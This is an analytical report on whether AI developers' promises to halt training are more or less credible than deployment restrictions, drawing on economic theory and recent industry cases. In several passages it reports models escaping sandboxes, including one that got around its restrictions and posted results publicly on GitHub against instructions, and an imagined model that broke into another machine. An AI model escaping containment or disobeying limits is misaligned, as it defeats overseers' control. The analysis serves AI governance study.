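So what the developer does during the halt matters a great deal. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives whether or not anyone builds on the land. A developer that locks a model's weights away so that nobody can run them stops the model from doing damage, but also stops anyone from testing it. The developer would learn more by keeping a copy available to investigators on an isolated network. OpenAI did something similar with its training systems in September,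 when it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and then fixed the previously unknown flaws they found.

The developer's best choice also depends on how much of the damage it would pay for. If it expected to pay only $200 million of the $1.5 billion, proceeding at once would be worth $160 million to it on average, compared with $140 million for halting first. Everyone else would still be better off if it halted first.

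If the danger in the example were misuse by customers, withholding the model could give the company the same chance to investigate for less than $40 million, because training would continue. But a misaligned model would still be running inside the company, so restricting deployment would not preserve the choice that matters, however easy the restriction was to lift.

#### Costs that stop when the halt stops

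The same theory can also support delaying a halt. Pindyck considers a $2 billion policy to cut pollution, which a government can adopt now or reconsider in ten years. If the government can never recover the money, waiting is better by $87 million. If it could recover 90% by reversing the policy after good news, acting now would be better by $98 million. Lasting harm also favours early action. When Pindyck halves the rate at which the pollutant disappears, acting now is better by $162 million even if the government can recover none of the money.

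Pindyck notes that a policy's cost is partly recoverable if the spending is spread over time and the government can stop it. The same applies to much of a halt's cost. A developer that expects to halt for three months but clears the model after two weeks loses only those two weeks. Starting a halt is therefore less risky than it sounds. The exceptions are losses that happen all at once, such as the departure of a research team or a missed deadline for a large contract.

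### Published weights and dependent customers

Some deployment decisions are harder to reverse than any halt. A developer that has published a model's weights can take down its download page, stop issuing updates and ask hosting companies to remove the files, but people who already have copies can keep using them. They can also undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, as Holden Karnofsky notes in a 2024 primer on safety commitments, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank.

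By contrast, a developer can easily reverse a decision to withhold the weights by publishing them later if the worry proves unfounded. A cautious developer would therefore sell access through its own servers first and publish the weights only after seeing how people use the model. The same reasoning applies to theft, because neither a restriction nor a halt can recover stolen weights. Under Karnofsky's example of a commitment, a developer without adequate protections should not "deploy or even store" a sufficiently dangerous model.

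A model can be hard to withdraw even if it stays on the developer's servers. For example, a hospital group might spend a year building its appointment and records software around one model. Its staff would test the software with that model, and its regulator might approve the combination. If the developer then withdrew the model without notice, the hospital's work would be disrupted and it would probably consult its lawyers. A developer that expects such disputes will want stronger evidence before withdrawing a model than before delaying one that nobody uses yet. In practice, much of the flexibility claimed for restrictions applies only to those imposed before launch.

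A short halt can be about as easy to lift as a restriction. OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models 11 days after pausing them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic's delay was even simpler to end because the training run had not begun, so there was no checkpoint to restore. Ranking restrictions as easier to undo than halts is about right when comparing a long halt with restrictions on an unreleased model, but wrong when comparing a two-week halt with restrictions on a model that half the hospitals in a country depend on.

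### Easy to start, easy to stop

A developer needs less evidence to begin a response that it can end cheaply. It also needs less evidence to end it.

Dixit (1992) observed in *Investment and Hysteresis* that firms tend to wait well past the point of expected profit before they invest, and then stay in business through long periods of losses. Investing and closing are both costly to reverse, so firms wait for better evidence before doing either. The economics paper *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* shows that the gap between the conditions for starting and stopping tends to widen as unrecoverable costs rise.

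If halting meant breaking up the training team and surrendering the chips, a developer would halt only when the danger looked severe, and would then be slow to restart. A developer that can halt and restart easily will halt on weaker warnings, but it will also restart on weaker reassurance. This is fine if the reassurance comes from better tests, but worse if the only change is that a rival has launched a product.

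Reassigning staff can make a halt harder to reverse, because moving many people back takes longer than changing a start date. UA.News reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety, security and monitoring during its delay, and was transferring more than a hundred other employees.

### Fixing the restart conditions in advance

A restart condition states what must be true before a developer resumes the work it has halted. Many promises to stop introduce one with the word "until". In Karnofsky's example, the developer may not deploy or store the dangerous model until it can put the required protections in place. OpenAI's condition for Critical models is weaker because the company only has to specify adequate safeguards.

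The simplest condition is a date. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve future models, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Everyone inside the company can tell when 14 days have passed, but the wait helps only if investigators can finish useful tests in that time. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei himself had recommended 60 to 90 days. For its pretraining delay, Anthropic combined a date with a judgement, saying it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. This guards against an automatic restart in January but leaves the company to decide what counts as satisfactory.

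A stricter condition would name the fault and the evidence needed to show that it has been fixed. The developer of the model that broke into another machine might have to explain why the model did so, correct the cause, and have people outside the training team repeat the test many times without another break-in.

Such conditions are useful for restrictions too, but they matter more for halts. A developer can reopen access to a few customers, watch what they do and close it again. A misaligned model may do irreparable damage soon after it starts running again, before any customer uses it. The developer can restart cautiously, as OpenAI did by barring internet access, but it still has to decide whether the model is safe enough to run. The pressure to restart grows because the developer loses more of its lead each week. Customers also notice when access reopens, whereas OpenAI announced its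 restart three weeks after it happened.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. But a condition for ending a pause, if written today, may test for the wrong thing. Karnofsky warns that many current evaluations could look ill-conceived in a year or two. A rigid condition also gives up some of the option value that justified the pause, because the developer can't act on evidence that nobody foresaw. A reasonable compromise is to set minimum requirements in advance and let the developer add to them as it learns more, but not remove any.

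Karnofsky also suggests that voluntary commitments could include an escape clause that releases a developer if a rival that ignores such commitments comes close to building more capable models. This clause is also a restart condition, and a developer could meet it without making its own model any safer.

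## What outsiders can see of each response

The case for trusting restrictions also depends on what outsiders can observe. Suppose a reporter has internet access and a credit card, but no contacts inside a developer and no legal power to demand its records. She can learn a good deal about whether the developer is keeping a promise not to release a model, but very little about whether it is keeping a promise not to train one.

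### What anyone can check about a restriction

Outsiders can most easily check whether the model is on sale. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, announced that the company would not make the model generally available. If Mythos had appeared in Anthropic's app or price list after that, customers would have noticed within hours. A developer can hardly hide a general release, because customers have to be able to find the product.

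If the developer has released the model but blocked some functions, the reporter can send requests that the model should refuse. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One attempt therefore proves little, since Astra may answer a forbidden request even when it is working as OpenAI expects. If it answers half of 200 such requests, that suggests OpenAI has loosened the restriction. The reporter's results may not hold for other people, because OpenAI sets stricter limits for accounts it considers higher risk.

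She can also look for safety documents. Developers usually publish a system card, also called a model card, with each major release. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists the company's cards and when each was last updated, so anyone can check whether a card exists.

### The missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, though it promoted the model as its most capable yet. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described the missing model card as an apparent violation of several public promises. Google had agreed at the White House in 2023, for example, to publish a safety report for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. On 2 April, a spokesperson told the reporters that the documents were "forthcoming". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview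 Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, about three weeks after the launch.

Outsiders noticed this lapse quickly because the launch set a deadline for the card. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called the launch the most significant release without any safety information that its author could recall. It added that OpenAI, too, had first released Deep Research, a tool that carries out research tasks, without a system card.

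Public criticism didn't stop the release, and the card left critics unsatisfied. Google said it would publish a fuller report once per model family. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, worried this could leave out specialised versions of a model, which can behave very differently from the original.

Outsiders also couldn't tell who had tested the model. In April, Google did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether British or American government testers had examined it. Fortune (2025) reported that in late August, after British lawmakers complained about the delayed safety report, Google DeepMind said the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. Outsiders could see within days that a document was missing, but they waited more than four months for Google's account of who had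 tested the model.

The case shows that outsiders can catch a lapse in public documentation, but not how often they miss one, because the press can't report lapses that nobody has noticed.

### Where a restriction is hard to see

#### Selected customers and governments

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partner organisations that maintain important software, on terms that limited them to using it for cybersecurity work. It also gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations. The reporter could confirm that she couldn't buy the model, but not how many partners had it or whether they kept to the terms.

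Anthropic later released one model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and goes only to a few trusted partners. If Fable 5 refuses a reporter's request, the reporter learns that the public version is restricted, but not who has the unrestricted one.

#### Silent changes

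A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it without changing its name, so test results may be out of date within days. Documents are easier to check because readers can save copies. When OpenAI changed some of Astra's test results between the first and final versions of its launch post, Fortune (2026) reported the discrepancies. OpenAI replied that most scores vary by a few percentage points with the exact checkpoint and test run, and that its fixes gave the best estimate of how the available model performs. Customers can't compare the current model with a saved copy, so they may notice that it behaves differently but can't easily tell a weakened safeguard from ordinary variation.

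#### Internal use

Internal use is the hardest thing for outsiders to see. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) says that when a model is released publicly, it enters the market, users report problems, researchers analyse it, journalists cover it and competitors examine it, but that internal use generates "no such signals".

A year earlier, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collected publicly known examples of internal use and found only a handful. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. An academic paper revealed that Meta used a language model to write software tests for Instagram and Facebook. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. In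 each case, the public depended on the company or one of its employees for the information.

Developers have published more since then. OpenAI now releases figures on how much its researchers use AI agents, and has argued that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. These disclosures are useful, but outsiders cannot check them. When Mythos turned out to be a larger advance than expected, Anthropic interviewed the people involved and then attributed the advance to human research rather than help from earlier models. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, a set of forum notes, quotes Anthropic as admitting that it was "least able to substantiate publicly" this evidence, because the details were research secrets.

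Regulators also rely on what developers tell them. Kwon and Casper found that California's and New York's frontier AI laws require developers to submit quarterly summaries of internal use, but neither law sets up an independent way to verify them.

This matters most for misalignment risk. Google DeepMind's framework extends some restrictions to the company's own high-risk uses of a model. Outsiders would find those restrictions about as hard to check as a halt.

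### What a halt looks like from outside

Outsiders don't see a developer's training runs, so a developer that stops a run looks to them much like one that continues it.

In 2026, OpenAI halted internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods, after the model repeatedly got around its restrictions. The public already knew the model existed, because OpenAI had announced that the model had solved a mathematical problem. But the company did not disclose the halt until 20 July, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), several weeks after restoring limited access. While the halt lasted, outsiders could not have given OpenAI credit for it or noticed if the company had broken it.

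The same model did leave one public trace. OpenAI had told it to post the results of an experiment only to the company's Slack, but the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sealed environment and posted them publicly on GitHub as well. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants in the same programming contest had already seen the method and used it. Internal use is therefore slightly more visible than Kwon and Casper suggest, but the post appeared only because the model disobeyed its instructions, and outsiders cannot tell from code on GitHub whether a company has halted anything.

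#### Moving or renaming the work

In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models "intended for deployment". Outsiders cannot see which models a company intends to deploy, so they cannot tell which runs such a pause covers. OpenAI also kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it continued smaller-scale training, partly to test its safeguards. A dishonest developer could make a similar announcement and then split the large run into smaller ones, or describe further training as "evaluation". There is no sign that OpenAI did this, but a reporter would have had no way to find out.

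*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and the commitments were often too vague for readers to tell whether a company had kept them. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development. If a company promises only to consider a pause, even someone with full access to its data centres could not show that continuing to train broke that promise.

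#### Late and ambiguous traces

Training a large model uses a lot of electricity, but so does serving customers or running other experiments on the same chips. If a developer halts a training run and moves the chips to other work, electricity use may change little. Chip orders are no better a sign of a halt, since deliveries can continue during one.

A later release proves that training happened, but not when. If a developer releases a surprisingly strong model six months after a halt, it can say that it finished most of the training before the halt began. Figures given at launch also come too late to help anyone check a halt during training. For example, OpenAI said at Astra's launch in September that it had built the model on its largest training run ever, using more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

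| | Restriction on public release | Halt to training or internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Visible sign of compliance | Customers cannot buy the model, or it refuses blocked requests | None, because outsiders never saw the work |
| Visible sign of a breach | Customers can use the model or the blocked function | A leak, or a later model that is stronger than expected |
| Who is likely to notice | Customers, reporters, researchers and rivals | Staff |
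| How soon | Often within hours or days | Weeks or months later, if ever |
| Innocent explanations for an apparent breach | Few | Many, including customer traffic, other projects and work done before the halt |

### How much a quiet month proves

Bayes' rule shows how far a month without bad news should raise the reporter's confidence. Let F mean that the response is in force, B that the developer has broken its promise, and Q that the month passes quietly, with no sign of a breach. Then:

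P(F | Q) = P(F) × P(Q | F) ÷ [P(F) × P(Q | F) + P(B) × P(Q | B)]

P(F | Q) is the probability that the response is in force, given a quiet month. The inputs are illustrative, not measured. The reporter starts out 70% confident that the developer is keeping its promise. If it is, she has a 98% chance of a quiet month, with the other 2% allowing for false alarms. If the developer has broken its promise, the chance that the breach stays hidden for the month is 5% for a promise not to release a model and 85% for a promise not to train one.

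In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such promises, developers keep 700 and break 300. Of the 700 kept, 686 produce a quiet month. If the promises are about release, only 15 breaches stay hidden, so honest developers account for 686 of the 701 quiet months, or about 98%. If the promises are about training, 255 breaches stay hidden, so honest developers account for 686 of 941 quiet months, or about 73%.

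| | Promise not to release | Promise not to train |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence at the start | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of a quiet month if the developer complies | 98% | 98% |
| Chance of a quiet month if it does not | 5% | 85% |
| Confidence after a quiet month | 98% | 73% |
| Confidence after an apparent breach | 5% | 24% |

A month with no sign of a broken promise is strong evidence that a developer has withheld a release, but weak evidence that it has halted training. A more suspicious reporter, who starts out 40% confident that the developer is keeping its promise, would become 93% confident after that month if the promise was to withhold a release, but only 43% confident if it was to halt training. A developer with a poor reputation therefore can't do much to repair it by quietly keeping a promise to halt.

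Each further quiet month adds less to the reporter's confidence in the halt, because a developer that has hidden a training run throughout March can probably hide it in April by the same means. Even if each month were an independent test, she would need about 21 quiet months to become as confident in the halt as one month made her in the restriction.

The 5% figure applies only to a general release. A secret arrangement with one government might be as easy to hide as a training run. If so, seeing no violations for a month would be as weak a sign of compliance with a restriction as with a halt.

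### Whether leaks make up the difference

One could object that 85% is too high, because large AI companies employ thousands of people and often fail to keep secrets. Anthropic, for example, had two accidental leaks within a week in March 2026. On 26 March, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) revealed that the model Mythos existed. Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft announcement of Mythos, where anyone could find them. Five days later, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had also exposed the code of its programming tool, Claude Code.

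The public learned of Mythos from a leak 12 days before Anthropic published the model's system card, but 30 days after Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February. By then, according to the leaked draft announcement, Anthropic had finished training the model and some customers were already trying it. Anthropic had written the announcement because it planned to publicise Mythos, whereas a developer secretly breaking a halt would have no reason to write one.

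Deliberate disclosures by staff are better evidence for the objection, because an employee may want to expose what the company wants to hide. But the known examples are mostly late or general. The Anthropic employee's remark about the model of May 2022 appeared in print in 2023, after ChatGPT had made such models famous. Transformer relays a report in *Wired* that several people who reviewed Google's products had quit because they felt the company hadn't fully addressed their concerns about various launches. Stix and colleagues cite a leaked memo in which Google's co-founder Sergey Brin wrote that the final race to human-level AI was under way. None of these disclosures exposed a training run that a company had promised not to carry out, though there may have been no such run.

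Suppose staff or accidents would nevertheless reveal half of all secret breaches within a month. In the example above, a month with no reported breach would then raise the reporter's confidence in the halt from 70% to 82%, well below the 98% for a release.

Leaks also have to arrive in time. The pause in RL training that OpenAI disclosed in August lasted two weeks, so a leak as slow as the one about Mythos would have come after it was over. Leaks would be more useful if a developer promised to stop all frontier training for six months but secretly continued, because hundreds of researchers would have to keep the secret for much longer. To check a short halt to a single run, outsiders would need something more dependable, such as inspections, computing records or outside evaluators with continuing access to the company.

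## When a promise to stop is credible

A developer usually promises to halt long before it has a model dangerous enough to trigger the promise. It gives up almost nothing by promising, and it can reconsider once the trigger is met and halting would require a sacrifice. To judge the promise, outsiders have to predict what the developer will want then, which may differ from what it sincerely wants today.

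### The commitment problem

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) described this difficulty in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. In one of his examples, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly swear never to identify him, but once free he would have no reason to keep quiet. Both men know this, so the kidnapper cannot rely on the oath, and the prisoner suffers because he cannot bind himself to silence.

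Schelling's remedy is to change one's own incentives in a way that others can see. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to convince the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so proves nothing, but he could make an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any price above $16,000 would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so his statement becomes true. Schelling also points out that the seller can offer the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet. A penalty for breaking a promise to halt has the same weakness if the developer can persuade whoever would collect it to waive it.

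A promise can fail even when its maker is well-meaning, well-informed and never changes goals. Kydland and Prescott give an example in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government doesn't want anyone to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build dams there. If people believed this, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses are standing, protecting them will be the best policy, so they build, and the government builds the dams.

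The government goes wrong by choosing what is best at each moment. When it decides about the dams, the houses already exist, so it takes them as given. It ignores how people's expectations of that decision affected whether they built at all. In Kydland and Prescott's main example, policymakers who reason this way about inflation end up with more of it and no less unemployment than if a rule had made them keep prices stable.

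A promise to halt has much the same structure. While a developer's models are fairly harmless, the promise may persuade lawmakers to leave the company alone and cautious researchers to join it. By the time the conditions for halting are met, the developer has already had much of that benefit, but most of the cost of halting is still to come. Investors are like the people building on the flood plain. If they expect the developer to continue despite its promise, they pay for data centres that would lose money in a halt, which makes it harder for the developer to keep its promise.

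### A condition for keeping the promise

A developer that weighs only its own gains and losses will keep a promise if:

C ≤ H + p × L

C is what the developer gives up by complying, and H is the harm to itself that it expects to avoid by complying. p is the chance that outsiders detect a secret breach of the promise, and L is what the developer loses if they do, such as customers, staff and freedom from regulation. A manager who would hate to break her word can count that in H, though outsiders will find it hard to measure.

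Schelling observes that enforcement needs someone able to punish and a way to tell whether punishment is due. The formula multiplies the penalty by the chance of detection, so neither deters a breach if the other is zero.

The following numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. They reflect the usual pattern, in which halting a model's development costs more than restricting its deployment, and outsiders notice a forbidden release far more easily than a forbidden training run.

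| | Restriction | Halt | Halt with certain detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying (C) | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of detection (p) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Loss if caught (L) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expected penalty (p × L) | 4.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Own stake needed to comply (H) | None | 9 | 5 |

The developer keeps the restriction even if it doesn't care about the danger, because it loses 2 by complying and would lose 4.5 on average by cheating. It breaks the halt, because it would lose 10 by complying and loses only 1 by cheating. Even if inspectors caught every breach, it would lose 5 by cheating, which is still half of what it would lose by complying.

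Raising the penalty could close the gap. With a 0.2 probability of detection, a developer with no stake of its own would have to face a loss of 50 before it halted. If detection were certain, a loss of 10 would be enough. Better detection and heavier penalties therefore make each other more effective.

The results depend on the assumed numbers, not on whether a promise is called a restriction or a halt. A developer that promised to withhold its best model for a year, at a cost of 6, would break that promise even with a 0.9 chance of detection. It would also break the low-cost restriction if it could secretly sell the model to a single government with a 0.2 chance of discovery. It would keep a promise to pause one small training run, at a cost of 0.8, even if nobody watched closely. Outsiders who trust restrictions more than halts are assuming that the costs and chances of detection are typical.

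### The developer's own stake

In the example, a developer halts under weak detection only if it expects halting to prevent harm to itself worth at least 9. That condition may be easy to meet, because a misaligned model could corrupt the developer's code, leak its secrets or bring lawsuits that ruin it. In the worst case, its managers would die along with everyone else.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a related argument about two states that can either race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or pause. Each state's choice depends on the capability gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the technological uncertainty and the harm from a superintelligence that nobody controls. Because that harm can fall on the winner too, a state may want a moratorium out of self-interest alone. A developer that stood to lose enough would likewise halt without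 inspectors or penalties.

The stake depends on how likely the developer thinks the danger is. Suppose the developer would lose 30 by continuing with a misaligned model. If *q* is the probability that the model is misaligned, then H = 30 × *q*, and the developer halts only if *q* is at least 30%.

In the earlier imagined case, a model broke into a neighbouring machine to repair a database. One investigator believes the model has learned to ignore limits whenever they get in its way, and puts the chance of misalignment at 50%. The head of the training team thinks the test instructions were badly worded and puts it at 10%. Both have seen the same logs and may be sincere, but the developer's stake is 15 on the investigator's estimate, well above the 9 it needs, and only 3 on the team head's.

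Misaligned models also make worse research assistants, so a developer loses less by halting one. If the developer loses 10 by halting a sound model but only 4 by halting a misaligned one, it should halt once q reaches 25%. This narrows the disagreement a little, but the investigator and the team leader still reach opposite conclusions.

The developer settles the dispute at a time when the estimate that lets the company continue is also the one that saves it the most money. Without faking anything, the managers can ask for one more test, or give more weight to the colleague who has been right before, and arrive at 10%. Outsiders who later learn that the company carried on will struggle to tell whether it broke its promise or honestly judged that the trigger was never met.

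Evidence about misuse can be ambiguous too, but testers can often find out whether a model can write working attack code by asking it to. They find it harder to tell what a model would do if it believed nobody was checking.

A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so its financial stake stops growing once the damages would bankrupt it, however many more people the model might hurt.

### Cheap promises and costly signals

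The argument so far implies that outsiders should believe a promise more when the developer gives up less by keeping it. But a well-established body of theory holds that people learn more about someone from an act that requires a large sacrifice than from one that requires little. On that view, a developer that halts a valuable model should earn far more trust than one that only delays a launch.

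*Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973) works out the idea for employers who cannot tell good applicants from poor ones. Poor workers produce 1 and good workers produce 2. Education doesn't change what either produces, but each year of it costs a poor worker 1 and a good worker 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a year and a half of education and 1 to everyone else. Studying that long would leave a poor worker with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and a good worker with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. Either would get 1 without studying, so only the good worker studies, and the employer can tell them apart. Any requirement between one and two years would also work.

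A signal is informative only if it costs the better type less than the worse type. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

Two kinds of costly signal matter for halts. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished leaders who sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, from leaders who tie their hands by publicly making commitments that their citizens would punish them for breaking. In his model, neither kind of leader bluffs, and leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. In 2023, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the theory of costly signals to AI, for both governments and companies.

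Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, found experimentally that low-cost signals of both of Fearon's kinds were no more credible than free ones, while high-cost signals were much more credible. He found the same for costs that the signaller commits to pay in future instalments. Small costs helped only when the signaller could recover them by following through, as when a state builds bomb shelters that would reduce its losses in a war.

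A published halt promise ties the developer's hands by raising L in the condition above. A sunk cost doesn't appear in that condition, because the money is gone whether or not the developer keeps its word. It can only change what outsiders believe about the developer's own stake.

The two views no longer conflict once we separate whether outsiders believe a promise beforehand from what they learn from a completed act. Suppose three developers in ten are careful, with a stake of 12 in avoiding the harm, and the other seven have no stake. Outsiders cannot tell them apart. All ten face the costs and detection chances in the table above.

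| | Restriction | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that would keep the promise | 10 in 10 | 3 in 10 |
| Chance that a developer is careful, before it acts | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that it is careful, once outsiders have confirmed that it complied | 30% | 100% |

Even careless developers would keep the promise to restrict deployment, so outsiders can rely on it but learn nothing about a developer's character when the developer keeps it. Most developers would break the promise to halt development, so outsiders can distinguish a developer that visibly keeps it from most others. Someone deciding today whether to rely on a promise should use the first row, while someone deciding how to treat a developer that has already halted should use the last row.

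#### What a completed halt can prove

Outsiders can draw the stronger conclusion only if they can confirm the halt. A careless developer can announce a halt and keep training, so the announcement alone requires almost no sacrifice.

The halt also has to set a developer back enough to deter careless ones. If a reputation for caution is worth 4 units to a company, because regulators go easier on it and researchers prefer to work there, then even a careless company will carry out a genuine halt that loses it 1 unit. When OpenAI limited work on Astra in August 2026, its total GPU allocation fell by only about 2%. A developer not especially worried about misalignment could have accepted that loss, so the limit was weak evidence of how OpenAI would act if a halt threatened its position.

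Even an expensive halt may fail to separate the two types. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They conclude that sunk costs are poorly suited to this, because an aggressive government gains more from its rivals' trust than a restrained one does. The aggressive government can wait, acquire the technology and then dominate its rivals, so it will accept any loss the restrained one accepts. Similarly, a developer that planned to race once lawmakers had stopped worrying might value their trust more than a sincere developer would. Spence's requirement would then fail, because the insincere developer would have more reason to accept the losses from a halt.

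Patell and Guest also describe two ways in which evidence from past behaviour can go out of date. First, the cost of halting can rise. A developer with a stake of 12 would keep a promise to halt that cost 10, but would break one that cost 40 because the model in question was about to automate most of its research. Second, leaders can change. An adversary has to consider who will be in government years from now, and a company can replace its chief executive faster than a country can replace its political system. A developer that halted at great expense in 2026 would deserve some extra trust afterwards, but less as its leaders left and the cost of halting rose.

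### Rewriting a promise in the open

A developer that doesn't want to halt can avoid both obeying and cheating by publishing a new policy that no longer requires the halt. Observability does not prevent this, because the developer makes the change openly.

An open revision usually costs less than a secret breach that comes to light. The developer hasn't lied, it can give reasons, and some of the reasons may be good. Suppose a revision costs 3 in criticism and lost goodwill. A developer with no stake of its own then compares:

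| Cost of each choice | Detection at 0.2 | Detection at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Halt as promised | 10 | 10 |
| Break the promise secretly | 1 | 4.5 |
| Rewrite the promise openly | 3 | 3 |
| Cheapest choice | Break it secretly | Rewrite it openly |

Better monitoring makes this developer more honest, but does not make it stop. Heavier penalties for cheating have the same limit. Even if a secret breach would certainly come to light and cost the company 50, it could still escape by paying 3 for a revision. The condition for keeping a promise therefore becomes:

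C ≤ H + the smaller of p × L and R

R is the cost of an open revision. The restriction from the first example still passes, since complying costs 2 and the easiest way out costs 3, but the halt fails by a wide margin.

The wording of a promise affects how hard it is to get out of. Schelling notes that someone who wants to back out of a commitment looks for an excuse, ideally a reinterpretation of the original words that the other side can accept. Loopholes that others can see in advance weaken the commitment. For maximum credibility, he recommends leaving as little room as possible for judgement.

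Few developers have followed that advice. When Stelling and colleagues checked whether twelve companies' policies required them to put development on hold if safeguards fell short, the best four scored 50% and the other eight scored 25% or less. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Meta's old promise to stop covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a threat, so it might not have applied to a model that matched a danger already available elsewhere. Wording like this may let a developer continue without revising its policy. Developers that had promised more could still revise their policies, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

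A developer has a legitimate reason to avoid a binding promise to halt. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that Schelling was wrong about how states behave. In Reiter's account, Cold War leaders avoided binding commitments, which could drag them into the wrong war, and made flexible promises instead. A developer that binds itself runs a similar risk, because a badly designed test could stop a safe model for half a year while less careful rivals overtake the developer.

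The analogy is imperfect because a government that fights a war to keep an old promise may destroy its own country, whereas a developer that halts wrongly loses money and position. Still, no sensible company will promise never to correct a mistake in its policy, and outsiders shouldn't want it to. They have more reason to object when a developer rewrites the promise after learning that one of its models is close to triggering a halt. If a developer can change its promise when the time comes to keep it, the promise commits it to little more than doing whatever seems best at the time.

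Open revision has one advantage over a secret breach in that other people can respond to it. Lawmakers can replace the lost promise with a law, customers can ask questions, and employees who joined because of the old policy can leave. If enough of them did, R would rise, and the next revision would look less attractive.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Much of the cost of a long halt comes from losing ground to rivals that carry on. A developer could therefore make its promise to halt conditional on its rivals halting too. Suppose a halt costs a developer 10 units, of which 3 come from idle chips and late products and 7 from lost position. If its rivals also stop, the developer keeps its position and the cost falls to 3.

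The danger matters as well, since a catastrophe caused by a rival's model could hurt the developer as much as one caused by its own. Take the sceptical team leader's estimate, under which a running model brings an expected harm of 3, and suppose that each company's model threatens both companies equally. Leaving out penalties from customers and regulators, the developer's results are:

| | Rival halts | Rival continues |
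|---|---|---|
| Developer halts | −3 | −13 |
| Developer continues | +4 | −6 |

The developer would rather have both companies halt (−3) than both continue (−6). But whatever the rival does, the developer scores 7 higher by continuing. If it trusts the rival to stop, it can continue alone and score +4. The rival has the same incentive, so two companies that both want a joint halt may both keep going.

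They can escape if each resumes as soon as it sees the other cheating, because a cheater then keeps its advantage only until the rival notices. On these numbers, and assuming that gains and harms build up evenly over time, cheating leaves a developer better off only if the rival takes more than 30% of the planned halt to notice, which is three weeks in a ten-week halt.

A rival's halt has to be observable. Schelling, writing about disarmament, remarked that without an outside authority, the only punishment a country can count on is its own withdrawal from the agreement. It can't respond that way to a breach it doesn't know about. If nobody can observe the halt, a dishonest developer can also resume work by claiming that its rival must be cheating.

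The developer needs to know about more than the rival's best-known training run. Patell and Guest explain that a country checking another's restraint must be confident about the AI systems it knows of and confident that there are no other powerful ones. Ruling out hidden systems could require tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole country. If there are several rivals, the developer needs this assurance about each, because any one that carries on can take the lead.

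The credibility of a pause also depends on its timing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that each choose a development speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady but slower rate. When the firms are equally advanced, both pause as long as their AI models are not too far beyond what safety research can handle. Past that point they race, presumably because waiting for safety research to catch up would take too long to be worthwhile. They can still end up racing even if safety research is almost as fast as development. Each firm's choice depends on both firms' capabilities, so a firm that could not see how far its rival had got could not tell whether to pause.

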